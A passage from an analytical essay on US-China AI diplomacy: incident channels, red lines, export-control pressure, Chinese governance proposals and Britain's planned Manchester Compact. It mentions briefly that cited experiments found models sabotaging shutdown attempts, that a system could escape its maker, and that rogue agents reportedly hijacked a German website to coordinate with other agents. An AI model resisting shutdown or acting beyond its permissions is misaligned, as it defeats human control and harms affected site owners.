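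Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge wants to move faster. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. The argument for it is that an emergency could happen before the United States and China trust each other. RAND's players in Robot Insurgency reached the same view, but only after the simulated attack had begun.

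In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought the next phase of talks could not deliver a crisis mechanism or red lines. They were too pessimistic about the mechanism, since the governments agreed to an incident channel two months later, but so far the governments have not agreed on red lines. Without them, an official who receives an alert will not know how seriously the other government takes the incident. A red line around state cyber operations would be easy to cross without being detected, and might fail as the 2015 agreement on commercial espionage did. Red lines on criminals' use of AI look more promising, because neither government would have to give up anything it wants to do itself.

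### Whether pressure would help

McGuire supports narrow safety talks but thinks China will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. He puts China about eight months behind and proposes tighter export controls to widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. If China were that far behind, he argues, it would benefit from even modest limits on American AI, and it would comply for fear that the United States would detect cheating and retaliate. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis, and he would rather use pressure to create the conditions for an agreement than wait for a similar crisis.

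The November chip restrictions support one part of this argument, since the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite them. The later steps are doubtful. A leader with a two-year advantage would have less reason to accept limits and would face strong pressure at home to use its lead rather than trade it away. In Stafford and Trager's model of a technology race, a leader that gets too far ahead stops offering a deal. Chinese leaders who expected this would have more reason to race and would rely more on Chinese chips, which American officials would find harder to track. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the American chips it can still buy because it is trying to build its own supply. If China complied only because it feared retaliation, the agreement would rest on deterrence rather than a shared danger.

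In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a National Institute for Public Policy journal article, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing "intends to cheat". Their best point is that American courts would enforce a treaty on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They also argue that China, because it is behind, would gain from any rule that slowed the leader, and that inspections would fail because AI has both civilian and military uses.

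The Soviet germ programme shows that a government can do what Dodge and Hochberg fear. But they go too far when they say that computing power can't be inspected or limited, since inspectors could at least count chips. They also assume that only the cheat would benefit, but if the forbidden system could escape from its maker, China would endanger itself by building it. Dodge and Hochberg cite experiments in which models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of such capabilities, but they don't consider whether Chinese leaders might have the same worry. A cheat would also gain little from the agreements reached so far, because they cover only talks and the reporting of accidents.

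Commentators in each country also suspect that the other country wants talks because it is losing. Dodge and Hochberg say that China favours arms control because it is behind. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said in September that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. A side that reads every proposal as a sign of weakness will find it hard to believe that both face the same danger.

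### The Chinese case for joint governance

Chinese officials say the two leading AI powers share a responsibility to govern the technology and spread its benefits. They want the United Nations to play the central role, so that a few rich countries do not write the rules. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese case is strongest on fairness, because countries that cannot build frontier models will still suffer if one escapes or reaches criminals, and they have little reason to obey rules they did not help write.

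Chinese scholars have made more practical suggestions, which would fix the main gaps in the incident channel. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun distinguishes competition over chips and models from shared risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control over agents. Sun wants each government to name the departments responsible and specify which incidents require notification. Zhou Bo, from the same Tsinghua centre, wants clear conditions for making contact in an AI crisis, and common rules if possible.

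American critics reply that China has used such talks to seek relief from export controls. Lim and Kok also report that Beijing objects to safety measures that could restrict its ability to catch up, an objection that would rule out most limits on development. The suspicion is fair, but the United States has taken a similar position. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Neither government currently accepts joint governance that might affect its position in the race.

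### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to Burnham's office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

Disclosing incidents more widely would add the most to what the United States and China have agreed, because their channel helps only the two governments. The Jerusalem Post reports that rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in the spring of 2026 and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. An American warning to Beijing would not have helped the website's owner. A wider system could also collect reports from victims, who sometimes notice an attack before the developer does.

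Both rivals belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block or weaken the compact. At the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had already urged G20 members to take a hands-off approach. China is more open to international rules but would rather make them through the United Nations or an organisation China has proposed.

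Earlier summits suggest that the United States and China could agree on a vague text. Both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The compact would be a real advance if both countries promised to report defined kinds of incident to other countries, or to let outsiders test their models before release. A general promise to keep humans in control would add little to what Xi and Bessent have already said.

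Britain has some useful expertise, because its AI Security Institute has tested both American and Chinese models. But China may not accept a close American ally as an independent judge, and the institute has no power to inspect foreign laboratories. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain is asking the United States and China to accept checks that it has not yet written into its own law.
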